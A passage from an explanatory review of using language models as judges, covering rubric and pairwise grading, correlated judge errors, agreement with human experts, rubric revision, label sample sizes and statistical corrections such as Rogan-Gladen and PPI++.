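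Penalties distorted GPT-5.4's totals. It gave the intermediate, good and excellent responses an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for things they did well, which is the intended order. But it also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, and the excellent responses came last. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores raised that share only from 57% to 63%.

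A longer response gives a judge more to find fault with, which would explain the pattern. But the longer responses may also have contained more errors, as GPT-5.4 judged. "Excellent" describes what the prompt asked Claude to write, and nobody established that each response was better. The most experienced lawyers agreed least with the intended order. Those with seven years' experience or less preferred the higher level about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with at least 20 years. The groups are small, but experienced lawyers may be less impressed by length or may have a different idea of good work.

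Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers are more mixed and often differ in which legal issues they address, a difference rubrics are good at detecting. Yang and colleagues partly tested this with responses that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 chose the response with the higher average quality 58% of the time in pairwise comparison and 45% of the time with a rubric. Pairwise comparison did better again, but no lawyers took part in this test.

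The main comparison also changed two things at once, since the lawyers either scored single responses with a rubric or compared two responses without one. It therefore can't show what would happen if they compared two responses with a rubric. On RubricBench, judges compared two responses with a rubric, and the human-written criteria helped a great deal. Nagl reports that on four US law school exams, adding pairwise comparison to the professor's rubric gave no further improvement.

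Comparisons seem to make experts more consistent with one another in other fields. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Kendall's W measures how similar several people's rankings are, with 1 meaning identical. It was 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for comparisons, and the advantage remained when both methods used the same number of judgments. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and the experts rated the paintings without a detailed rubric. The researchers also needed some ratings to convert the rankings into scores from 1 to 5.

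### Which tasks benefit most

For questions with checkable answers, experts should probably spend most of their time on the reference answer. It needs to include acceptable alternatives, because a judge given only one solution may mark down a correct answer reached another way. Nagl describes this problem in a benchmark of German legal cases, where the judge disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that students reached by a different line of reasoning.

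A short rubric written for the assignment is a sensible starting point for scoring essays. The evidence that more detail helps is weak, and some judges get worse with it, so it makes sense to test any longer rubric on essays that people have already scored.

For professional work, the grading criteria can matter more than a sample solution, because several answers may be acceptable and someone has to decide what earns credit. In a study of 87 German law exam scripts that Nagl reviews, giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its QWK with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The grading scheme helped more than the sample solution, the opposite of what Lin found for the Taiwanese exams. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 worse. On the four US exams, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.93 with the professors' grades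 when it used their rubrics, and 0.66 to 0.80 when it used a simple prompt. The professors' grades and rubrics presumably reflect the same views, so this comparison favours the rubric somewhat.

Pairwise comparison is a reasonable choice when the aim is only to find the better of two pieces of work and they are similar in length and formatting. A pass mark requires criteria covering the errors that should fail an answer outright. Nagl describes a language-model judge that graded answers to a Polish exam for members of a public procurement appeals board. The judge had both the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental legal errors.

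## Agreement among judges and agreement with experts

A second language model might have been just as generous to the Polish judgments as the first. Developers often use a panel of judges in the hope that one model will catch another's mistakes, but this works only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose two panels of three judges mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail, and each judge gets 20 wrong. On the first panel, the judges' errors are independent. On the second, all three judges miss the same problem in 15 answers, perhaps a wrong fact in a fluent explanation, and each gets five more answers wrong that the others get right.

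| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Any two judges agree | 68% | 90% |
| All three agree | 52% | 85% |
| Majority verdict is correct | 90% | 85% |
| Unanimous verdict is correct | 98% | 82% |

The judges with the shared blind spot agree much more often, but their majority verdict is less accurate. A developer without the correct answers could compare the panels only by how often their judges agree, and would probably choose the worse one.

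Even judges from different companies share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

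effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), and on a second dataset the best judge was more accurate than the panel (84.2% against 77.7%). Some of these errors may be defensible, because a third of the pairs were ones people had disagreed about most. The judges also had no rubric. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes,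 2.0, when the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

Judges may share errors because they respond to the same surface features, as Song and colleagues argue, or because they misread the rubric in the same way. Under one HealthBench criterion, a reply passes only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In a trial run for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply failed the first step of the criterion, then marked the criterion as met. Luna gave no explanation, so its mistake may have had a different cause.

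### Agreement on checkable and subjective criteria

To tell whether judges agree for good reasons, researchers need to compare how well judges agree with one another, how well people agree with one another, and how well judges agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) makes these comparisons for 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges scored each answer on three rubrics. One rubric, task quality, concerned constraints that a rater could check, and the researchers class the other two as subjective.

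| Rubric | Between judges | Between people | Between judges and people | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

The first three columns of figures are average correlations between pairs of raters. On the two subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. Agreement among the judges alone would have made them seem as good as human raters.

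Judges and people must be measured against the same reference. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three human scores, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between people. It rose because averaging removed some of the noise from the human scores, not because the judges improved. For a fairer test, the researchers held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

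Mukherjee and colleagues also used this test to check whether more judges would help. On task quality, the average of two judges was already closer to the human scores than the held-out person was. On the subjective rubrics, even the average of all five was not as close, and they estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never close the gap. They report the results as angles between sets of scores, which can be converted to correlations by taking the cosine. The five-judge average had a correlation of about 0.38 for linguistic acceptability, against 0.43 for the held-out person, and 0.41 against 0.44 for hallucinations. These differences are small, but the test compares five judges with one person, and an average of five people would probably have done better than one.

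Only one rubric was checkable, so it's hard to be sure that checkability explains the difference. Whether an answer contains an invented fact isn't obviously subjective either, but raters have to know the facts to tell, and the judges and the people may have known different things. The gap also varied by language, from almost nothing in Telugu to a large one in Bengali.

The same study found a wider gap on medical advice in three Indian languages. When 14 judges chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with one another but 0.128 with human choices. The dataset merged the human raters' choices into one set of labels, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from disagreement among the raters.

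### Rewriting or dropping contested criteria

When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. It seems sensible to find the contested criteria and clarify them, which a developer could do without paying for any human scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this on three datasets:

- **SummEval:** news summaries that three experts had rated on four qualities
- **HealthBench:** replies to medical questions, with physicians' verdicts on single criteria
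- **USR:** chatbot replies that three people had rated on six qualities

The rubrics had 75 clauses after Claude Opus 5.5 split up any that were combined. Five judges (Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) graded a fifth of each dataset, clause by clause. The researchers selected the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and Opus rewrote each one once, with access to the answers that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. If the judges had unanimously passed some answers and unanimously failed others, the new clause included one or two pairs of these as examples. Human scores were not used to choose or edit the clauses.

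Almost any edit that adds examples might make judges agree more. To control for this, Opus made the same kind of edit to an equal number of unselected clauses, 23 in each version. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests in advance. The experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges.

| Dataset | Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
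| SummEval | Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| | Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| | Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Original | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| | Contested clauses rewritten | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| | Other clauses rewritten | 0.359 | 0.665 |
| USR | Original | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| | Contested clauses rewritten | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| | Other clauses rewritten | 0.678 | 0.748 |

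The last column uses a different measure for each dataset (Kendall's tau, macro F1 and a rank correlation), so the figures are comparable only within a dataset.

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised the judges' alpha by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). The rise was 0.074 compared with the control, so it mattered which clauses Opus rewrote. Agreement with the experts showed no detectable change. The estimated change was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with a small gain or a small loss.

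The other two datasets gave null results. Alpha fell by 0.012 on HealthBench and rose by 0.027 on USR, both less than the 0.05 the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth counting. Agreement with people didn't change significantly on either dataset. HealthBench was a weak test, because Opus rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those applied to only 15% of the graded items.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the others. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one on SummEval (−0.022) comes very close. A plausible explanation is that disagreement among the judges doesn't show which reading of a clause the experts had in mind. For example, "includes the important information" could require every main point, or only that the summary not waste space on trivia. A rewrite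 may specify a reading the experts didn't intend, and all five judges will then apply it. The researchers suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, took the other option and dropped the contested criteria. They scored each criterion by how often a panel of at least three judges was unanimous:

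measurability = (1 + answers with a unanimous verdict) / (2 + answers graded)

The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme scores for criteria with only a few graded answers. The strictest setting keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. For 20 graded answers, the judges must be unanimous on at least 17 (18/22 = 0.82), because 16 would give a score below the threshold (17/22 = 0.77).

On JudgmentBench, the legal benchmark, the strictest setting raised kappa with the human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. The judges' verdicts didn't change; kappa rose because the calculation left out the criteria on which they disagreed. This increase doesn't conflict with the results of *Agreement Without Alignment*, which kept every criterion in the test.

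Dropping the criteria that judges disagree on can also remove difficult criteria that matter. Chen and colleagues report that the filter kept 286 of 624 criteria for one kind of financial task and 81 of 195 for another, but they don't report how many it kept on JudgmentBench.

Unanimity among the judges was also a poor predictor of whether they were right about a legal criterion. The correlation between a criterion's measurability and the judges' agreement with the human verdicts on it was only 0.127. The correlation was much higher on the financial tasks, at 0.56 to 0.59, but language models produced the reference labels for those tasks. On JudgmentBench, the judges marked criteria as met 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human raters. If every judge is too lenient about a criterion, they will agree with one another and the filter will keep it.

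### Changes in meaning that judges miss

The detailed results of *A Judge Should Know What Changed* suggest that a panel can also agree because none of its judges detects what an answer claims.

The seven judges in that study assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits to each claim, and three people who didn't know which version was the edit decided whether it now claimed more. Only edits that the majority confirmed counted. These are the average rates at which the judges changed their verdicts:

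| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| **Claim covers more** | |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | 44.5% |
| Extended to another domain | 44.5% |
| One observation stated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| **Claim is more certain** | |
| Conditions removed | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | 21.0% |
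| **Meaning unchanged** | |
| Clauses reordered | 8.4% |
| Tone changed | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | 2.9% |

Overall, the judges responded to 38.3% of edits that made a claim broader and 26.2% of those that made it more certain. All seven judges responded less often to added certainty, though for one of them the difference was close to zero. If a report changed "may improve" to "improves" without new evidence, the judges would therefore usually give it the same verdict as before. A panel of these judges would probably often agree that an overconfident claim was fine.

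The judges detected between 9.3% (Llama 4 Scout) and 56.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of all substantive edits. All seven were fairly small or cheap models, so the best current judges may detect more. The researchers also chose each judge's cut-off score so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. A lower requirement would have let the judges detect more of the substantive edits.

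Agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a judge evaluates the meaning of the answers either. The researchers trained a simple program that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It picked the answer people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge could therefore match a fair number of these labels using surface features alone, so it's useful to report such a program's result alongside the judge's.

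### How much experts agree

HealthBench provides unusually good data on how often experts disagree. Its criteria, written by physicians and weighted from −10 to +10 points, are applied by a language model. To check that model, HealthBench also collected physicians' verdicts on 34 general criteria. The original grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians and agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

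Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply in one conversation, graded on one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who gave random verdicts at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is therefore only about 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36. Their disagreement also limits how well any judge can do, because a judge can match only one of two physicians who disagree. Even an ideal judge would match an individual physician's verdict about 89% of the time (77.5% plus half of 22.5%).

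Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the verdicts into three parts. The physician's identity explained 2.4%, so little of the variance came from some physicians being consistently stricter than others. The criterion explained 15.8%, because replies meet some criteria much more often than others. The other 81.8% was specific to the case, and it includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies that both physicians recognised.

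The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement among physicians. They disagreed slightly more on criteria with evaluative language than on factual ones, but this explained about 1% of the variation. Rewriting the worst of the 34 criteria would therefore probably leave most of the disagreement. The disagreement seems to come from how a particular reply fits a particular criterion, which is hard to predict from either one alone.

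Missing information made disagreement more likely. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares each row's odds of disagreement with those in the first row. Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. Perhaps physicians who are unsure of the right treatment can still agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. But when the patient's age or medication is missing, one physician may assume the likely facts while another expects the reply to include a question about them.

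This suggests that fuller conversations could reduce disagreement, but not by much, because these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation. The comparison may also be partly confounded, because disagreement was highest (30.0%) in the part of the benchmark about whether a reply should ask for more information, where conversations with missing context are presumably common.

In 94% of HealthBench cases, only two physicians gave a verdict, so a disagreement between them is a tie and leaves no majority to compare a judge with. *Agreement Without Alignment* excluded ties, as many studies do, so its figures for agreement with physicians leave out the cases that physicians found hardest to agree on.

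### What a pooled label hides

When there are more than two raters, researchers usually combine their scores into one label, often the median, and treat it as the correct answer. As with the disputed Thai bar answers, a judge that scores between two groups of raters can match this label without agreeing with any rater.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three software benchmarks in which people had rated code summaries, commit messages (developers' descriptions of their changes) and code readability. The raters often disagreed. Six raters scored 400 commit messages from 0 to 4 on how well each explained the reason for a change, and for half of the messages their scores differed by at least two points.

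On those 200 contested messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, while the people had an alpha of 0.40 with one another. This comparison is unfair in the same way as the one with averaged scores in the Indian-language study, so He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five. Human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Over all 400 messages, people were slightly ahead, at 0.78 against GPT-4's 0.75.

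A second problem with choosing contested items is that measured agreement among their raters is bound to be low, because an item counts as contested when its raters disagree. The judge's scores weren't used to select the items, so its measured agreement isn't lowered in the same way. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the three raters was about zero.

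To test whether this lead meant anything, He and colleagues held out one of the three human raters to act as the judge. They called a summary contested if the other two raters disagreed, and compared the held-out rater with those two. The held-out rater's lead was 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The raters came from one pool, so the held-out raters can't really have been that much better than the others, and GPT-4-turbo's lead isn't evidence of superhuman judging either.

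He and colleagues recommend publishing every rater's scores and reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low agreement. For studies that need a single number, they propose a measure that gives more weight to items on which people agree. A score of 0 means no better than random scoring, and 1 means as close to the human ratings as people are to one another.

Suppose three people all rate an answer 5 out of 5, and a judge rates it 4. A random scorer would differ from the people by 2 points on average, the judge differs from them by 1, and they differ from one another by 0. The judge is halfway between random scoring and human agreement, so its score on that item is (2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 0.5. If the three people had given 1, 3 and 5, they would differ more from one another (2.67 points on average) than a random scorer would from them (1.73), and the item would get no weight.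 Dropping such items makes the measure less sensitive to noise, but it also mostly excludes a judge's performance on the answers that are hardest to grade.

Newer judges did not reliably do better on these benchmarks. A study by He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems that combine several judging agents. None of the five beat the best judge from the original studies in more than four of nine comparisons, and nearly all were significantly below the human baseline when all items counted. The researchers reused prompts written for the older models, so the newer ones might do better with prompts designed for them.

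## Using expert labels to test and correct a judge

A newer judge doesn't reliably agree more closely with experts, so a team needs to test its judge on its own material, using a sample of outputs that experts have labelled. The team can also use these labels to correct the judge's overall results, within limits.

### Testing the judge on a sample

The sample should resemble the outputs the judge will score, with similar requests, the same models and roughly the same mix of good and bad work. Experts label each output with the locked rubric, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which model wrote the output. The team then compares the experts' labels with the judge's verdicts, one criterion at a time.

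Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for developers, recommends using three or more experts and having them write down a reason for each label, which helps the team work out later why the judge disagreed. To save time, it also suggests having experts correct labels drafted by a language model, but the drafts could anchor the experts and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

For each criterion, the team should count false accepts, where the judge marks the criterion as met but the experts say it isn't, and false rejects, where the judge does the opposite. In Zhu's test on science answers, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so they are the obvious ones to rewrite first.

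The imbalance can be much worse. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback.

When failures are rare, a random sample may contain hardly any. A team can instead have experts check a larger share of the outputs the judge flagged than of those it passed, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 replies as failures. Experts check all 50 and confirm 30, then check 50 of the 950 replies that passed and find one failure. The judge caught 30 of the 31 failures they found, or 97%. But each passed reply they checked represents 19, so the one missed failure stands for about 19. A better estimate is 30 / (30 + 19), or 61%, and even this is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed failure.

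When failures are rare, most flags can also be false even if the judge is usually right. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. Only 0.6% of the flags from its automated evaluators were correct. The team softened the rubrics, chose a judge model for each evaluator and required several runs of the judge to agree on a failure. After these changes, 49% of flags were correct, and the evaluators still caught every example in a synthetic set of egregious failures. Egregious failures are the easiest to catch, though, so the test doesn't show whether the softer rubrics cause the evaluators to miss subtler ones.

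After finding the errors, the team can change the judge's prompt, examples or model, and then test the judge on labelled outputs that were not used to make the changes. If the team changes the rubric, the experts may need to relabel the sample, because the standard may have changed. The team needs to repeat the test whenever the judge model, the rubric or the kind of output changes.

### How many labels to collect

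If a judge agrees with the experts on 80% of 200 outputs, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.055

The judge's true accuracy is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or 800.

The margins are wider when each kind of error is measured separately. If the experts consider a criterion unmet in only 40 of the 200 outputs, the false-accept rate is estimated from those 40 alone, so a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of about 12 percentage points.

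Related verdicts also provide less information than the same number of independent verdicts. Zhu's 1,800 verdicts came from only 13 questions. The overall error rate was 4.7%, and the interval that accounts for this grouping runs from 2.6% to 6.9%, about twice as wide as it would be if the verdicts were independent.

Google recommends 30 to 50 labelled outputs for developing a judge and another 15 to 20 for a final test. The final test is large enough to catch a badly broken judge but too small to show that a judge is good. A judge that gets 18 of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%. If one output in ten is a failure, the final test will contain about two failures.

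### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can estimate what the pass rate would have been without them. Sensitivity is the share of answers deserving a pass that the judge passes, and specificity is the share deserving a fail that it fails. (Google's guide treats a failure as the thing to detect, which swaps the two.)

The judge's passes include good answers that it correctly passed and bad ones that it wrongly passed. If θ is the true pass rate:

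observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

The true rate is therefore:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, this is a classic estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for measuring how common something is with an imperfect test. Suppose a judge passes 40% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80:

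(0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 = 28.6%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 286 should pass, and the judge passes 257 of them. It also passes 143 of the 714 that should fail, for a total of 400. The correction gives a better estimate of the overall pass rate, but it can't identify which 143 of the 400 passes are wrong.

The two error rates are also estimates, and their uncertainty widens the interval. If the team knew both rates exactly, the margin on the 28.6% would be 4.3 points. If it estimated them from 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be 8.6 points. Having the judge score 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would only reduce the 8.6 points to 7.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of expert labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty and a way to allocate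 the labels that narrows it.

The correction works badly when the judge is weak. With the error rates AICET reports, the denominator is about 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge in the example had passed only 15% of answers, the formula would give a true rate of −7%.

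A more serious problem is that the judge's error rates may differ between the models being compared. Suppose the judge passes 40% of the answers from each of two models, but its specificity is 0.80 for the first and only 0.70 for the second, perhaps because the second model's mistakes are more fluent. The true pass rates are 28.6% and 16.7%, but a team that measured the error rates only on the first model would report 28.6% for both. Self-preference could cause the same problem when the judge grades models from its own family. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge behaves the same way on all of them. It makes sense to check this with expert labels for at least a few answers from each model.

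In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied the correction to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To get an interval for the corrected result, they recalculated it 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the two error rates.

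This is careful work, but the estimated false-accept rate of 3.2% comes from only three mistakes among 94 pairs. That imprecision matters a lot if similar pairs are rare. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, and one or two more mistakes would have brought it close to zero. The researchers also acknowledge that they had to assume constant error rates across all the pairs.

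### Combining expert labels with judge scores

In the example with 1,000 answers, if the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the same model's output, the experts' labels alone give the pass rate with a margin of 6.3 points, which is better than the 8.6 points from the corrected judge. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the pass rate directly.

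Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's scores with the expert labels. In its original form, it takes the judge's average score over many unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the experts' scores and the judge's on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 40% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 43% and the experts pass 28%. The judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 15 = 25%.

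A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = expert rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method picks the value that makes the estimate most precise, which for this judge is about 0.5:

0.28 + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.43) = 0.265

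The judge passed slightly more of the labelled answers than of the others, so the labelled sample was probably a little better than average, and the estimate moves down from 28% to 26.5%. These are the approximate margins for a judge with the error rates in the example and a true pass rate of 28.6%:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | ±3.0 points, but centred on 40% |
| Correction, with error rates estimated from 200 labels | ±8.6 |
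| 200 expert labels alone | ±6.3 |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 |

In this case, adding the judge's scores helps about as much as 100 extra expert labels would. A better judge would help more, and a useless one would do little harm because its scores would get a weight near zero.

PPI++ also works even if the judge's error rate differs between models, provided that the team labels a random sample of answers from each model. Its main drawback is the amount of labelling, since comparing ten models with 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels. The older correction can reuse one labelled set for all ten, at the risk described above. For scores on a longer scale, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator that first predicts the expert score from the judge's score and then corrects the average using the labelled answers.

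### Whether a judge can replace a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater is closer to the remaining raters on each item. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters. The test allows the judge to be slightly worse than a person because it is cheaper.

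Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, with four prompting methods on ten datasets. The models sometimes passed, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

Passing the test shows that a judge agrees with the other raters about as well as one of them does. This is easy to achieve if the raters hardly agree with one another, and if they all miss the same mistakes, a judge that misses them too will do well. The result applies only to the task and rubric tested.

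The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower than the all-human panel's. About 100 items are often enough. The method would suit data such as HealthBench's, where different physicians graded different cases.

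### Predicting individual raters

Experts who disagree may have different but consistent standards, and a judge could learn each one. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) did this for conversations in which people used an AI system to look for information. A language model answered nine rubric questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer, which preserves more information than a single score.

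A small neural network then learned to predict each human rater's scores from these probabilities. Some of its parameters were shared by all raters and others were specific to each rater, so it could use the same nine answers to predict different scores for, say, a rater who dislikes long responses and one who cares mainly about citations. Its predictions of overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, were typically off by less than 0.5 points, about half the error of the uncalibrated method.

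The language model's own answers often disagreed with the raters', so most of the benefit came from learning how to interpret the model's answers. This makes the final score harder to audit, because a neural network produces it and nobody can recompute it by adding up verdicts. The network also can't learn a new rater's preferences without labels from that person, and its prediction of someone's satisfaction doesn't establish whether an answer is correct.

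Later methods tend to be simpler or easier to inspect. RULERS fits its scores to the overall human scale rather than to individual raters. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* fits a regression to a small set of human labels to correct each judge's bias, and reports that this beat majority voting and other ways of combining judges. *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates a judge's biases in the same statistical model that researchers use to analyse their results. This could help test the pass-rate correction's assumption that a judge is no more lenient towards one system than another.

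### Official and industry guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on the draft by the end of March.

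*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more specific advice on judges. The network includes the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and six other countries. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample and to keep logs of the judge's work, and it suggests considering several judges or prediction-powered inference. It also asks evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading at all, because automation can push them towards measuring what is easy for a machine to score.

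Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends pass/fail labels over numeric scores. Its guide to expert judges advises developers to revise the rubric until agreement among the experts reaches a kappa of at least 0.61. A lower kappa is a reasonable prompt to look for ambiguities, but the threshold is a poor rule for accepting a rubric because kappa also depends on how common each label is.

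Google published a broader method for auditing judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three parts: checking whether repeated scores are stable, comparing the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures, and using several judges while scoring each criterion separately. Google also suggests that comparing at least two models can reveal when evaluations are getting worse without immediate human review. This can work when only one judge changes, but it won't catch a mistake that both judges make.

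The network's guidance doesn't set a minimum accuracy for judges, which is probably right because the harm from errors varies so much. Google gives the example of an app that writes company mottos, where missing a toxic motto is much worse than flagging a harmless one, so the goal is a judge that catches every toxic motto. Showing that a judge does this takes a lot of labels, because one that catches all 20 toxic mottos in a test could still be missing about one in seven in general.
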